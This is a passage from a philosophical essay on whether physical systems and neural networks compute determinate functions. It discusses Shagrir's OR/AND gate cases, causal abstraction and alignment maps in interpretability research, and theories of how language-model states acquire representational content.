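$$wy + b = -w\bar{y} + (w + b)$$

A researcher who prefers the AND description can flip the sign of the weight, adjust the constant and predict the same activations everywhere else. If $w$ is positive, she can infer from the weights that firing pushes the next unit up, but not that firing means true.

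Fixing the meanings of the network's inputs and output doesn't determine what the middle unit computes either. Suppose $x_1$ fires if a review contains "great", $x_2$ fires if it contains "superb", and an output of 1 means the review contains at least one of these words. The middle unit could still be an OR gate, with the next unit copying its result, or an AND gate that detects the absence of both words, with the next unit reversing its result.

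In many real networks, firing and silence are not quite equivalent. A ReLU unit has one silent value, zero, but many firing values, which later weights pass on in proportion. This is a good practical reason to describe the unit by what makes it fire. But the OR and AND descriptions still match on every activation, so it isn't clear that a researcher who describes the unit by what makes it silent has made a mistake about the network.

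The reading weights help more with grouping. Suppose only one unit reads Shagrir's first gate, and it fires only when the gate's output is above 5 volts. Low and medium outputs then have the same effect on the rest of the system, which is a reason to group them. But if another unit reads the gate with a threshold of 2.5 volts, the system uses both groupings. And many weights in a transformer multiply a graded value and pass it on without dividing the values into groups.

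This could affect a claim about sentiment. A language model might combine two clauses of a film review into a state that is positive if both clauses are positive, negative if both are negative, and neutral otherwise. This is Shagrir's first gate, with sentiment in place of voltage. Given the same measurements, the model computes AND if we group neutral with negative, and OR if we group neutral with positive.

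### The arm with two sensors

In 2025, Shagrir and Egan disagreed about a case in which a gate's surroundings seem to determine whether it computes OR or AND. Shagrir imagines a gate, S, connected to a mechanical arm with one pressure sensor on the left of its grasping surface and one on the right. In the first scenario, the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. In the second, it moves only if both are. S is physically the same in both scenarios.

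One way to get these results is to connect the two-range gate differently in each scenario. The gate's output is low only if both inputs are low. In the first scenario, a pressed sensor sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm. In the second, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm.

| Pressure | First scenario: voltages | First scenario: arm | Second scenario: voltages | Second scenario: arm |
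|---|---|---|---|---|
| both sides | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |
| left only | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| right only | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | still |
| neither side | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |

Shagrir says that OR explains the arm's movement in the first scenario, while AND explains it in the second. Since S hasn't changed, something outside it must make the difference, and he suggests it is what the voltages represent. High voltage represents pressure in the first scenario, and low voltage represents it in the second.

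In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan agrees that external facts matter but says they are ordinary causal facts about which voltages reach S and what the arm then does. These facts may support describing S as representing something, but this description is only a gloss and doesn't explain the behaviour. How S responds to a given voltage is a fact about its own causal organisation. She says that once we specify how S behaves under the different voltages, its computational description is fully determinate.

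Egan is right that an engineer could predict every movement of the arm from the circuit diagram without mentioning representation. But S responds to voltages in the same way in both scenarios, so that response can't make S an OR gate in one and an AND gate in the other. If the causal facts determine which gate S is, they must include its connections to the sensors and the arm. Even then, they determine this only if we count pressure and movement as true. If we count their absence as true, the arm in the first scenario stays still when there is no pressure on the left *and* none on the right, which makes S an AND gate.

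However, Shagrir's answer needs the same convention. He describes the low voltages in the first scenario as also having a content, that there is no pressure. So the high output represents pressure on the left or the right (an OR), while the low output represents no pressure on the left and none on the right (an AND). To choose between them, we have to count the presence of pressure as true, and we could have applied that convention to the pressure itself. So I don't think the arm case shows that content is needed, although it does show that S alone doesn't determine which function we should cite.

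### Are OR and AND one computation?

Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo deny that we have to choose. As Shagrir reports their views, Dewhurst identifies the computation with the physical mechanism, which for the three-range gate means all nine rows with their voltages. Coelho Mollo replaces the voltages with letters, so that a device made of something else can have the same table. Both accept that content may be needed to call a gate AND or OR, but deny that these names describe its computation. Colin Klein's *Computational Individuation: Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy* also leaves the labels out of computational theories, according to Shagrir. Two structures are isomorphic if a one-to-one renaming of their parts turns one into the other.

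I find this reply convincing for relabelling. "At least one word of praise is present" and "it is not the case that both are absent" seem to be two descriptions of the same processing. The reply has the awkward consequence that an adding machine and a slide rule would perform the same computation, but we could accept this and say that the slide rule combines lengths while its user multiplies. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares the problem with one about the two square roots of −1, which mathematicians treat as different numbers even though swapping them leaves the structure of the complex numbers unchanged. The low and high voltages of an OR gate are easier to tell apart, because high is the output in three of the four rows, but the structure doesn't determine which of them to call true.

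Isomorphism doesn't remove indeterminacy of grouping, because XOR and OR are not isomorphic. In this case, Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo have to say that the full three-range table is the only computation. Shagrir objects that almost any physical difference would then be a computational difference. Two sensors could never perform the same computation if only one of them distinguished 0–1 volts from 1.5–3 volts, even if both used the same AND function to detect the same things. Coelho Mollo accepts this result, because a device with more stable states can carry out more functions. Dewhurst calls the threat to computational equivalence "a serious issue".

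The problem would be worse for trained networks. GPT-2 and Pythia have different weights, so their activations almost never match in detail. Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in both, but if only the most fine-grained structure determined what a network computes, the two could hardly share a computation that uses such a direction.

Dewhurst suggests that experts could pick out the properties that matter for what they want to explain. Shagrir replies that this helps only if the device has several computational properties to choose from, in which case we count different automata in different contexts, as step 2 says. That seems right, but it doesn't establish step 4. The experts might choose the AND description because it answers their question, not because any voltage stands for apples.

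### Can immediate inputs and outputs decide?

Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that something outside a device helps determine what it computes, but he denies that this outside factor has to be content. It might be the keyboard and display of a computer, or the sense organs and muscles of an animal. If a high output from the three-range gate moves an arm, and medium and low outputs leave it still, then medium and low count as the same output and the gate computes AND.

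Shagrir answers that the arm may have the same problem as the gate. Suppose we look more closely and find that high outputs cause large movements, medium outputs cause medium movements and low outputs cause none. We then have to decide whether a medium movement counts as movement. If it does, the gate computes OR; if it doesn't, the gate computes AND. Saying that the gate computes a three-valued function doesn't remove the problem, because we could add further degrees of movement and ask again.

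How serious this is depends on the device. A light that is either on or off gives Piccinini a sharp boundary. A language model has one too if it always prints the token with the highest score, because each token either appears or it doesn't. But this boundary is at the network's output, which the hidden states affect by degrees through many later layers. We could use it to establish that two patterns of activation lead to the same printed word, but not to decide where to divide the values of a particular hidden unit.

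Shagrir also argues that content should win when it conflicts with the immediate effects. In his example, the gate's outputs represent kinds of fruit and also drive an arm:

| Output | What it represents | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| high | orange | moves |
| medium | orange | still |
| low | apple | still |

We need the OR description, which groups medium with high, to explain how the device sorts fruit, and the AND description to explain how the arm moves. Piccinini agrees that scientists sometimes give computational explanations of tasks described in terms of content, such as detecting edges. Shagrir therefore concludes that content at least sometimes determines the computation.

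I think this shows that "How does it sort fruit?" and "Why does the arm move?" have different answers, but not that either answer is *the* computation. The example also assumes that a medium output represents an orange. Someone who thinks a state's content depends on its effects would want to know why, since the arm treats a medium output the same way as one that represents an apple.

### Can function in an environment decide?

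Shagrir reports that Nir Fresco, Marc Artiga and Marty Wolf appeal to facts about the environment when the nearest inputs and outputs aren't enough to fix what a system computes. They rely on the system's function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Suppose the gate is part of an animal, and natural selection preserved it because large movements brought the animal's ancestors fruit while medium movements brought them nothing. We could then group medium with low and say that the gate's function is to compute AND.

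Shagrir worries that the same question could come up again one step further from the network, because medium movements might reach small fruit. On an evolutionary account, if reaching small fruit also helped to preserve the gate, that supports grouping medium with high. But the history may not be precise enough to settle every case. Philosophers who appeal to evolved functions still disagree, for example, about whether the state in the frog's brain represents food or small moving objects.

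Shagrir also offers a dilemma, originally aimed at Piccinini. If the function always selects the same automaton as the content, he says, then appealing to the function merely explains content in other terms, which the semantic view can accept. If the two sometimes select different automata, we have a case like the fruit sorter, in which he thinks content determines what the system computes.

The first half of the dilemma seems too quick, because function and content could always pick out the same automaton and still be different things. A heart has a function but doesn't represent anything, and the gate in the animal could have the function of computing AND even if none of its voltages stood for fruit. The function would then pick out the automaton without content, and step 4 would fail for that gate. This seems to me the most promising reply to Shagrir, provided the system's function is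 specific enough.

Training may not settle how a hidden unit's states should be grouped. It changes weights according to their effect on a numerical error, and that error is the same whether we group a neutral state with the positive state or the negative one. Training might favour one grouping if later layers treated two of the three states alike, but it wouldn't do so automatically.

### If the content is only interpretive

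The four steps don't require the content to be original. In 2001, Shagrir said that his argument works with any familiar theory of mental content, and his artificial example relies on content that an interpretation assigns to the device's states. So if an engineer decides to use the pair of gates for addition and counts medium as 0, her decision is enough to select the adder.

But she learns nothing new about the device by deciding this. The adder description and the two-OR description are both correct about the voltages, and no measurement of the gates could show that she chose the wrong one. She does have a good reason to prefer the adder description when she wants to know why the machine gives correct sums. Curtis-Trudel accepts this sort of relativity, holding that a physical system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme and several identities relative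 to different schemes.

In the same paper, Shagrir argued that a system's computational identity depends on its task but not on its observers. Scientists can choose whether to study how Mary's visual system works out depth, but they can't change the fact that it does. This is plausible for Mary's visual system, which was working out depth before anyone studied it. It is also fairly plausible for a pocket calculator, whose designers and users have settled what it is for. But Shagrir's claim doesn't determine what a hidden state computes when that state has no settled task of its own.

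Suppose two laboratories study the model that combines two clauses of a review. The first wants to find reviews that a film company could quote on a poster, so it groups neutral with negative and reports an AND gate. The second wants to find complaints, so it groups neutral with positive and reports an OR gate. If the network's states had original content, one laboratory might have the grouping wrong. If the laboratories are the only source of content, each is right relative to its own purpose, and before they arrived no content determined whether the network computed AND or OR. Shagrir seems willing to accept this last point. In a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, he says that when the internal states in such cases have no content at all, the system's computational identity is "truly" indeterminate.

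The first laboratory also can't cite its AND gate as evidence that neutral and negative reviews mean the same thing to the network, because it found an AND gate only after deciding to group them.

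## Can causal experiments alone settle which computation a network performs?

No experiment could settle the dispute between the two laboratories, because their AND and OR descriptions fit the same measurements. But most algorithms have several intermediate steps, and each step implies how the output would change if someone altered that step. One might hope that only one algorithm, matched to the network in only one way, would yield correct predictions for every step.

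Researchers who test such predictions are looking for a causal abstraction, a relation in which the effects of interventions on a simple model match the effects of corresponding interventions on a more detailed system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this relation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define what it means for a network or a brain to implement a computation.

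### Matching interventions

A causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and rules that determine each variable's value from those of others. A network's activations form a causal model, and so do the gates in a circuit diagram. Running the model means computing every variable's value from the inputs. Intervening means replacing a rule, most simply with a constant. Patching is this kind of intervention, and Tigges and colleagues used it on the sentiment direction.

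Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the simple model. An alignment map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into the variables of $H$, and a companion map $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The basic condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, she translates the intervention first, performs it on the simple model and runs that. Both routes have to give the same result, and the two models also have to agree when nobody intervenes.

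As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this condition doesn't locate the simple model's variables in the network. To locate them, the map must assign each one its own block of the network's variables, with no overlap between blocks. An abstraction that meets this further requirement is called constructive.

### A network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task from research on animal and infant thinking. The subject sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and no otherwise. Humans and chimpanzees succeed, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

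One algorithm for the task is a circuit of three equality gates. $B_1$ is 1 if the first two inputs match, $B_2$ is 1 if the last two match, and $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ match. Geiger and colleagues also write down, by hand, a ReLU network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Its first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

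At most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two inputs. Call this sum $a$, and call the corresponding sum for the last two inputs $b$. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, $a$ and $b$. The output layer combines these with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a-b| - 0.99(a+b)\big)$$

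An output of zero means yes, and anything above zero means no.

| Pairs | $a$ | $b$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both match | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| only the first pair differs | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| only the second pair differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| both differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

At least one copy of the paper prints the last two weights without their minus signs. With those weights, the network would output 1.98 when both pairs differ, which is wrong.

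The alignment map sets $B_1$ to 1 if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal and to 0 otherwise, and does the same for $B_2$ with $h_3$ and $h_4$. It sets $C$ to 1 if $y$ is zero. It ignores which member of a pair is larger, and nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

Suppose we give the network the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0.01, which means no. We then intervene by overwriting $h_1$ and $h_2$ with 0 and 1, the values they take when the first two inputs are 0 and 1. Now $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the output is 0, and the answer becomes yes. In the circuit, the corresponding intervention sets $B_1$ to 0. Since $B_2$ is already 0, the two match and $C$ is 1, which also means yes.

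As with Shagrir's gates, the labels remain free, since the same network would implement three XOR gates if 1 stood for "different".

### Turning the axes

Trained networks are rarely organized this neatly. In earlier experiments that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers trained a network on the pairs task and looked for sets of hidden units that behaved like $B_1$ and $B_2$, but found none. Training tends to spread a piece of information over many units and to make each unit carry several pieces at once.

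They needed a rotation of the hidden space. As a toy example, suppose $p$ is about the first pair and $q$ about the second, and two units hold $p+q$ and $p-q$. Neither unit corresponds to either pair, but if we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one new coordinate depends only on $p$ and the other only on $q$. A researcher can then rotate the activations, replace one coordinate with its value from another run, rotate back and let the network continue. With these interventions, the trained network did match the circuit of three equality gates.

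Geiger and colleagues build this step into their definition. A translation redescribes a system in new coordinates without losing anything, so that it can always be undone. A network implements a computation if, after some permitted translation, the computation is a constructive abstraction of it. The alignment map then covers both steps, the translation and the grouping that follows. (Some researchers use the term only for the translation.)

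Researchers usually find a rotation with a method called distributed alignment search. They pick an algorithm, decide how many coordinates each of its variables gets, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's. They then report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps on which the two agree. Because they train the rotation to make their hypothesis come out true, a high score supports the hypothesis only if a rotation could have failed to produce one.

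Translations more powerful than a rotation can match a device to a circuit in odd ways. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the pairs task, with two inner variables. $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches, but the output doesn't depend on it. $D_2$ computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs, and the output copies it. If we define $B_1$ as $D_1$ and let $B_2$ be 1 whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, we lose no information, and in the new coordinates the device is the circuit of three equality gates. But to set $B_1$ to 1, a researcher has to fix $D_1$ at 1 and also rewrite the rule for $D_2$, so that $D_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. It is hard to call this a discovery about the device, because the rewriting is what makes the answer depend on $B_1$. Whether the device implements the three gates therefore depends on which translations are allowed.

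### If any translation is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without restrictions on the translation, causal abstraction excludes almost nothing. They consider the interventions that researchers perform in practice, which copy values from runs on other inputs, and they make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
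- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. These include the circuit of three equality gates and a circuit that copies the first input and does everything else in a single step.

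The proof works because only countably many hidden states ever occur, even after all the permitted swaps, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. So there is a translation in which each new coordinate has a different value for every hidden state that occurs without a swap at that layer. Any one coordinate is then enough to determine the value of whatever variable the algorithm assigns to it.

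A swap then creates combinations of coordinates that never occur naturally, and the translation has to map each combination back to some set of activations. The proof maps each one to activations from which the rest of the network produces the output that the algorithm requires. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and because the network is continuous, there are uncountably many of them close together, so there are always enough.

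In effect, the translation computes the algorithm's answer and selects activations that make the network output it. The network only has to give different inputs different activations and be able to produce each answer. This is why one network can fit algorithms that share only their inputs and outputs.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps different inputs distinct if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also note exceptions. For example, ReLU units can merge different inputs, and some language models may be unable to rank certain tokens first.

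Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument. In Sutter and colleagues' construction, the system's causes and effects match the computation's, including under interventions. Many philosophers thought that requiring this match would block Putnam and Searle's argument.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They compared rotations with more flexible non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks.

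On the pairs task, researchers using rotations could locate the equality variables in the early layers of a small trained network, but accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which matched an earlier finding. With the non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Whether the variables appear to become harder to find deeper in the network therefore depends on which kind of map a researcher uses. The non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%.

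Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with all four. With untrained versions of the models, the alignment was 100% accurate.

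These untrained networks fall outside the theorem because they don't solve the task, and they also fail part of the definition of causal abstraction. Translating a state into new coordinates and back changes nothing, so without a swap, an untrained network gives its original answers, many of them wrong, while the algorithm gives the right ones. Interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't count these cases. A researcher who also checked the network's ordinary answers would reject the alignment, but this check wouldn't help with a trained network that solves the task.

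In the pairs task, one algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map, although a perfect map exists if the theorem's assumptions hold. The activations seem to contain the information the map would need, since Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same hidden state among 1,280,000. When they trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted those examples with over 99% accuracy. They conclude that their maps were too small to fit the full set.

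Geiger and colleagues take this difficulty as a sign that the required interventions are contrived. That seems right for the copying algorithm, but the maps for the equality gates and the names could be learned, and they worked on examples outside the training set.

### Many explanations of one small network

Flexible maps are only one source of trouble. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations of networks so small that they could test nearly every candidate. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, such as "at least one input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and in each version the intermediate units compute different things.

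Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that still behaves correctly when they remove the rest, and then work out what its units do. Using this method, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error, with an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations per circuit. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it under interventions. When Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms, both matched perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to place them.

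Méloux and colleagues treated descriptions that differ only in swapping 0 and 1 as the same, so relabelling doesn't explain the counts. Some of the variety is probably shallow, though, because the network has only 18 connections and many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily. The finding that two algorithms fit the same network is more serious, since each gives a different account of what happens between input and output.

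As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, possibly because the network then had fewer spare units.

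These are toy networks, and nobody can enumerate the possibilities in a language model. Méloux and colleagues moved closer to realistic data with a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

Shagrir needed only a possible device of this kind, but in these experiments, training normally produced networks that fit several algorithms. One could say that such a network performs all of them. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic position on which an explanation need not be unique, as long as it allows people to predict and control the network. They compare the situation with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This position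 is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change the network's answers, but a researcher who says that the network computes XOR by one algorithm *rather than* another needs a further reason.

### Would linear maps be enough?

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply to linear maps, and most interpretability researchers already use them. The restriction also has some justification apart from avoiding the theorem. If a linear map can extract a piece of information, a later layer probably can too, because each layer begins by multiplying its input by weights.

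Linear maps also separated trained from untrained language models better. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the names task at about training step 3,000. A large non-linear map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, while the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear hypothesis intuitively attractive, but they can't formally justify it. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task.

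Researchers who restrict the maps also assume something about how networks encode information. Some small networks use non-linear codes. For example, recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained language model, but researchers who test only linear maps are unlikely to find one.

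*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can combine causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher was looking for. More expressive maps make such spurious alignments more likely. In one test, they let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. But a failed or spurious alignment doesn't prove that the hypothesised variable is absent, because the model might encode it non-linearly. The paper therefore recommends trying more expressive maps on difficult tasks when simple ones fail, despite the added risk.

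Accepting only linear maps can't make explanations unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a single pair of causal models can have several alignment maps. When Méloux and colleagues placed algorithms in their XOR network, they matched variables directly to sets of units, without any rotation, and still found 159 placements. A researcher who accepts only linear maps also has to choose which algorithm to test, how many coordinates to give each variable and which inputs to use, and these choices depend on what she hopes to explain.

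### Could content choose the map?

Another response is to choose the map by what the network's states represent. Geiger and colleagues mention this option and cite Shagrir as one defender. If a hidden state represents that the first pair matches, a good map should translate it into $B_1 = 1$. This requirement would exclude the circuit that works out the whole answer in one step. That circuit has no separate state about the second pair, although one can recover that information from its answer.

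For this to work, the content has to come from somewhere other than the map. Information alone isn't enough, because if a layer keeps all inputs distinct, its activations carry information about every property of the input, including what every rival algorithm needs.

Causal role doesn't help researchers choose between alignment maps either. According to Geiger and colleagues, a hidden state's content depends largely on its role in the algorithm, and researchers use the alignment map to assign that role. They point out that permissive maps may therefore lead to too many claims about representation. If a network implements a hundred algorithms under a hundred maps, its states could have a hundred sets of roles, each suggesting different contents. Using one of these sets to justify the map that produced it would be circular.

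Interpretive content lets a researcher choose between maps by deciding that certain activations stand for a matching pair and rejecting any map that translates them differently. But the surviving map is then no more evidence about the network than the first laboratory's AND gate was. If the states had original content, researchers would need a way to discover it before settling on an algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues add that this response needs more than a purely interventionist view of explanation, which holds that explaining something means knowing how to control it and what would happen if things were different. Even the theorem's contrived maps fully meet that standard, because they give a researcher perfect control over every variable in the algorithm.

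### Predicting new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition of implementation and restrict what counts as a good explanation. A network may implement an algorithm under some strange map, but the algorithm may explain very little. They think a good explanation should usually help people predict what the system will do in cases they haven't observed.

Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she uses the circuit of three equality gates, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the state that seemed to represent sameness represented at most the sameness of faces. The same reasoning applies to networks. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which locating variables with linear maps helped researchers better predict a model's behaviour on variants of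 a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

Sutter and colleagues' own results support this response. When they trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained Pythia model. For the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one reasonably accurate. This difference between the two networks doesn't depend on anyone's decision about what the states mean.

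Whether an alignment generalises depends on how different the new inputs are. The perfect scores for untrained models also came from sentences that the map had not seen in training, although the names were familiar. So the alignment passed one test of generalisation and failed a harder one. The trained model might also fail if the test were harder still, with sentences about three people or sentences in Turkish. A researcher who studies how a model handles English pronouns wouldn't count a failure in Turkish against her explanation, but one who claims to have found a general way of tracking people would have to. What researchers want to explain therefore affects which test they choose, but not the result of that test.

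Under this criterion, the choice of algorithm therefore depends more on the network than it does under the other two responses. The criterion excludes maps that have merely memorised their examples, the worst case the theorem allows. But it doesn't always leave just one algorithm. On the names task, both the linear and the non-linear map passed. A network that computes XOR has only four inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, and every correct algorithm gives the same four answers, so no new case could distinguish them. The candidates might still differ in what they imply about how the network would change with further training, which Geiger and colleagues list as another thing people may want to predict. Someone who only wants to control the network as it is now would have no reason to test those implications.

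## Could a network's states have content without any interpreter?

When GPT-2 reads "I thought this movie was incredible", its activations move a long way along the sentiment direction. They would do so even if Tigges and colleagues had never found that direction. Several philosophers think such a state can also have its content whether or not anyone studies it. They look for the source of that content in the network's training, its links to the outside world, its use of the state, or the relations among its parts.

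### What training selected the state to do

Shea holds that representations are internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes which help a system perform some task. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, quotes the definitions from his book. An output is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the output in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
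- Natural selection, learning or the survival of the organism has stabilised the output, or someone designed the system to produce it.

On Shea's account, a state represents a condition if the correlation between the two plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task. In frogs, for example, the cells that trigger the tongue fire at both small dark things and nutritious flying objects, since these are usually the same. The correlation with small dark things explains the frogs' success only if we add that such things were nutritious. The correlation with nutritious objects needs no such addition, so Shea concludes that the cells represent nutritious flying objects.

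The same test applies to GPT-2. Its training lowered the loss

$$\ell = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

by adjusting the weights whenever a change would have made the actual next token more probable. This is a kind of learning from feedback, so predicting the next token is plausibly a task function of the network. The position along the sentiment direction correlates with the writer's approval of the film and also with the chance that words of praise will follow. But the correlation with approval helps prediction only because people who like a film tend to go on praising it. The correlation with upcoming praise helps without that extra fact. Applied strictly, Shea's test seems to give the state a content about the coming text, and not about anyone's opinion of a film.

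Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models can do better than this. They start from cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's thought experiment, in which someone tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each symbol leads only to other symbols, and a language model's vectors might likewise lead only to other vectors. Researchers have proposed grounding representations in several ways, such as in sensory images, a body of knowledge or conversation. Most of these connect one representation to another, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem is about reference, the link between a representation and what it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the problem is about reference but thinks it remains unsolved.

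On one account, a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so. Text can supply a network with information about films, for example, because what people write depends on the films they have watched. The chain from film to network is long, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of books and instruments.

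The selection they rely on is mainly fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If this training rewards accurate answers, it preserves states that carry information about the world, because an answer's accuracy depends on how the world is. They are more tentative about text prediction alone. It may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a network that tracks the position can better predict the next legal move.

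Fine-tuning could therefore give the sentiment direction new content. Suppose a company trains GPT-2 further to predict how many stars each reviewer gave. The state would then help predict the reviewer's verdict as well as the reviewer's next words.

But Shea's test raises a problem for fine-tuning too. When human raters score a chatbot's answers, training rewards the answers that the raters accept. If the raters share a false belief, training favours states that track that belief. The states' correlation with the truth helps only because raters are mostly right, so its role is mediated. A defender could say that the developers wanted the scores to measure accuracy, and Shea allows a designer's intentions to supply a task. The content would then still depend on people, though not on the researchers who later study the network.

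Some critics think that this dependence defeats the approach. In a comment on a later post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and a human judges the success in both cases. The best reply is that human selection can create a function that no longer depends on human opinion. For example, shepherds chose which dogs to breed, and the dogs' instinct is now for herding, whatever anyone thinks it is for. The controller might then have simple content of its own, which seems an acceptable consequence.

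### Content from outside the network

In philosophy of mind, externalism is the view that what a state is about depends partly on facts outside the system that has it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend it for AI systems in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argue that theories of how human words and thoughts refer can also cover machines, once we remove the parts that apply only to humans. One of their examples is a program that scores credit applicants. On an externalist view, a complete list of its weights would not reveal whose credit the score is about, because that depends on how the program came to be connected with the applicant.

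Suppose a computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match all of GPT-2's weights. The copy would continue every film review exactly as GPT-2 does. On accounts that rely on history, however, its sentiment state would represent nothing, because no training selected it. This is a version of the Swampman case, in which lightning accidentally assembles a person out of swamp matter. According to Egan, Shea can say that Swampman begins to have representations as he learns from his surroundings and survives in them. The copy of GPT-2 couldn't do this while its weights stayed fixed, so its states would represent nothing until someone trained it or put it to use.

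No experiment on the two networks could tell them apart. A researcher who accepts an account of this kind therefore can't establish what a direction represents by probing and patching alone. She also needs evidence about the training data and the objective.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives conditions that researchers can test more directly. A pattern of activations represents a property $Z$ in the context of a task if

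- the pattern carries information about $Z$,
- the system uses this information to perform the task, and
- the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent $Z$ for some input.

Let $Z$ be positive sentiment and let the task be to classify film reviews. Projections onto the sentiment direction differ between good and bad reviews, so the state carries the information. When Tigges and colleagues removed this direction, their model became much worse at the task, which is good evidence that the model uses the information. A researcher can also patch the component along this direction from a good review into a run on a bad one. If the network then calls the bad review positive, it is natural to say that the state misrepresents the review.

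*Representation in large language models* (2025) includes conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the one about misrepresentation. Harding wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but a mostly inaccurate representation may still produce robust success. For example, a rabbit that runs from every shadow is usually wrong that a hawk is near, but it lives longer because it runs. This is a good objection to the claim that errors explain failures, but it doesn't show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it.

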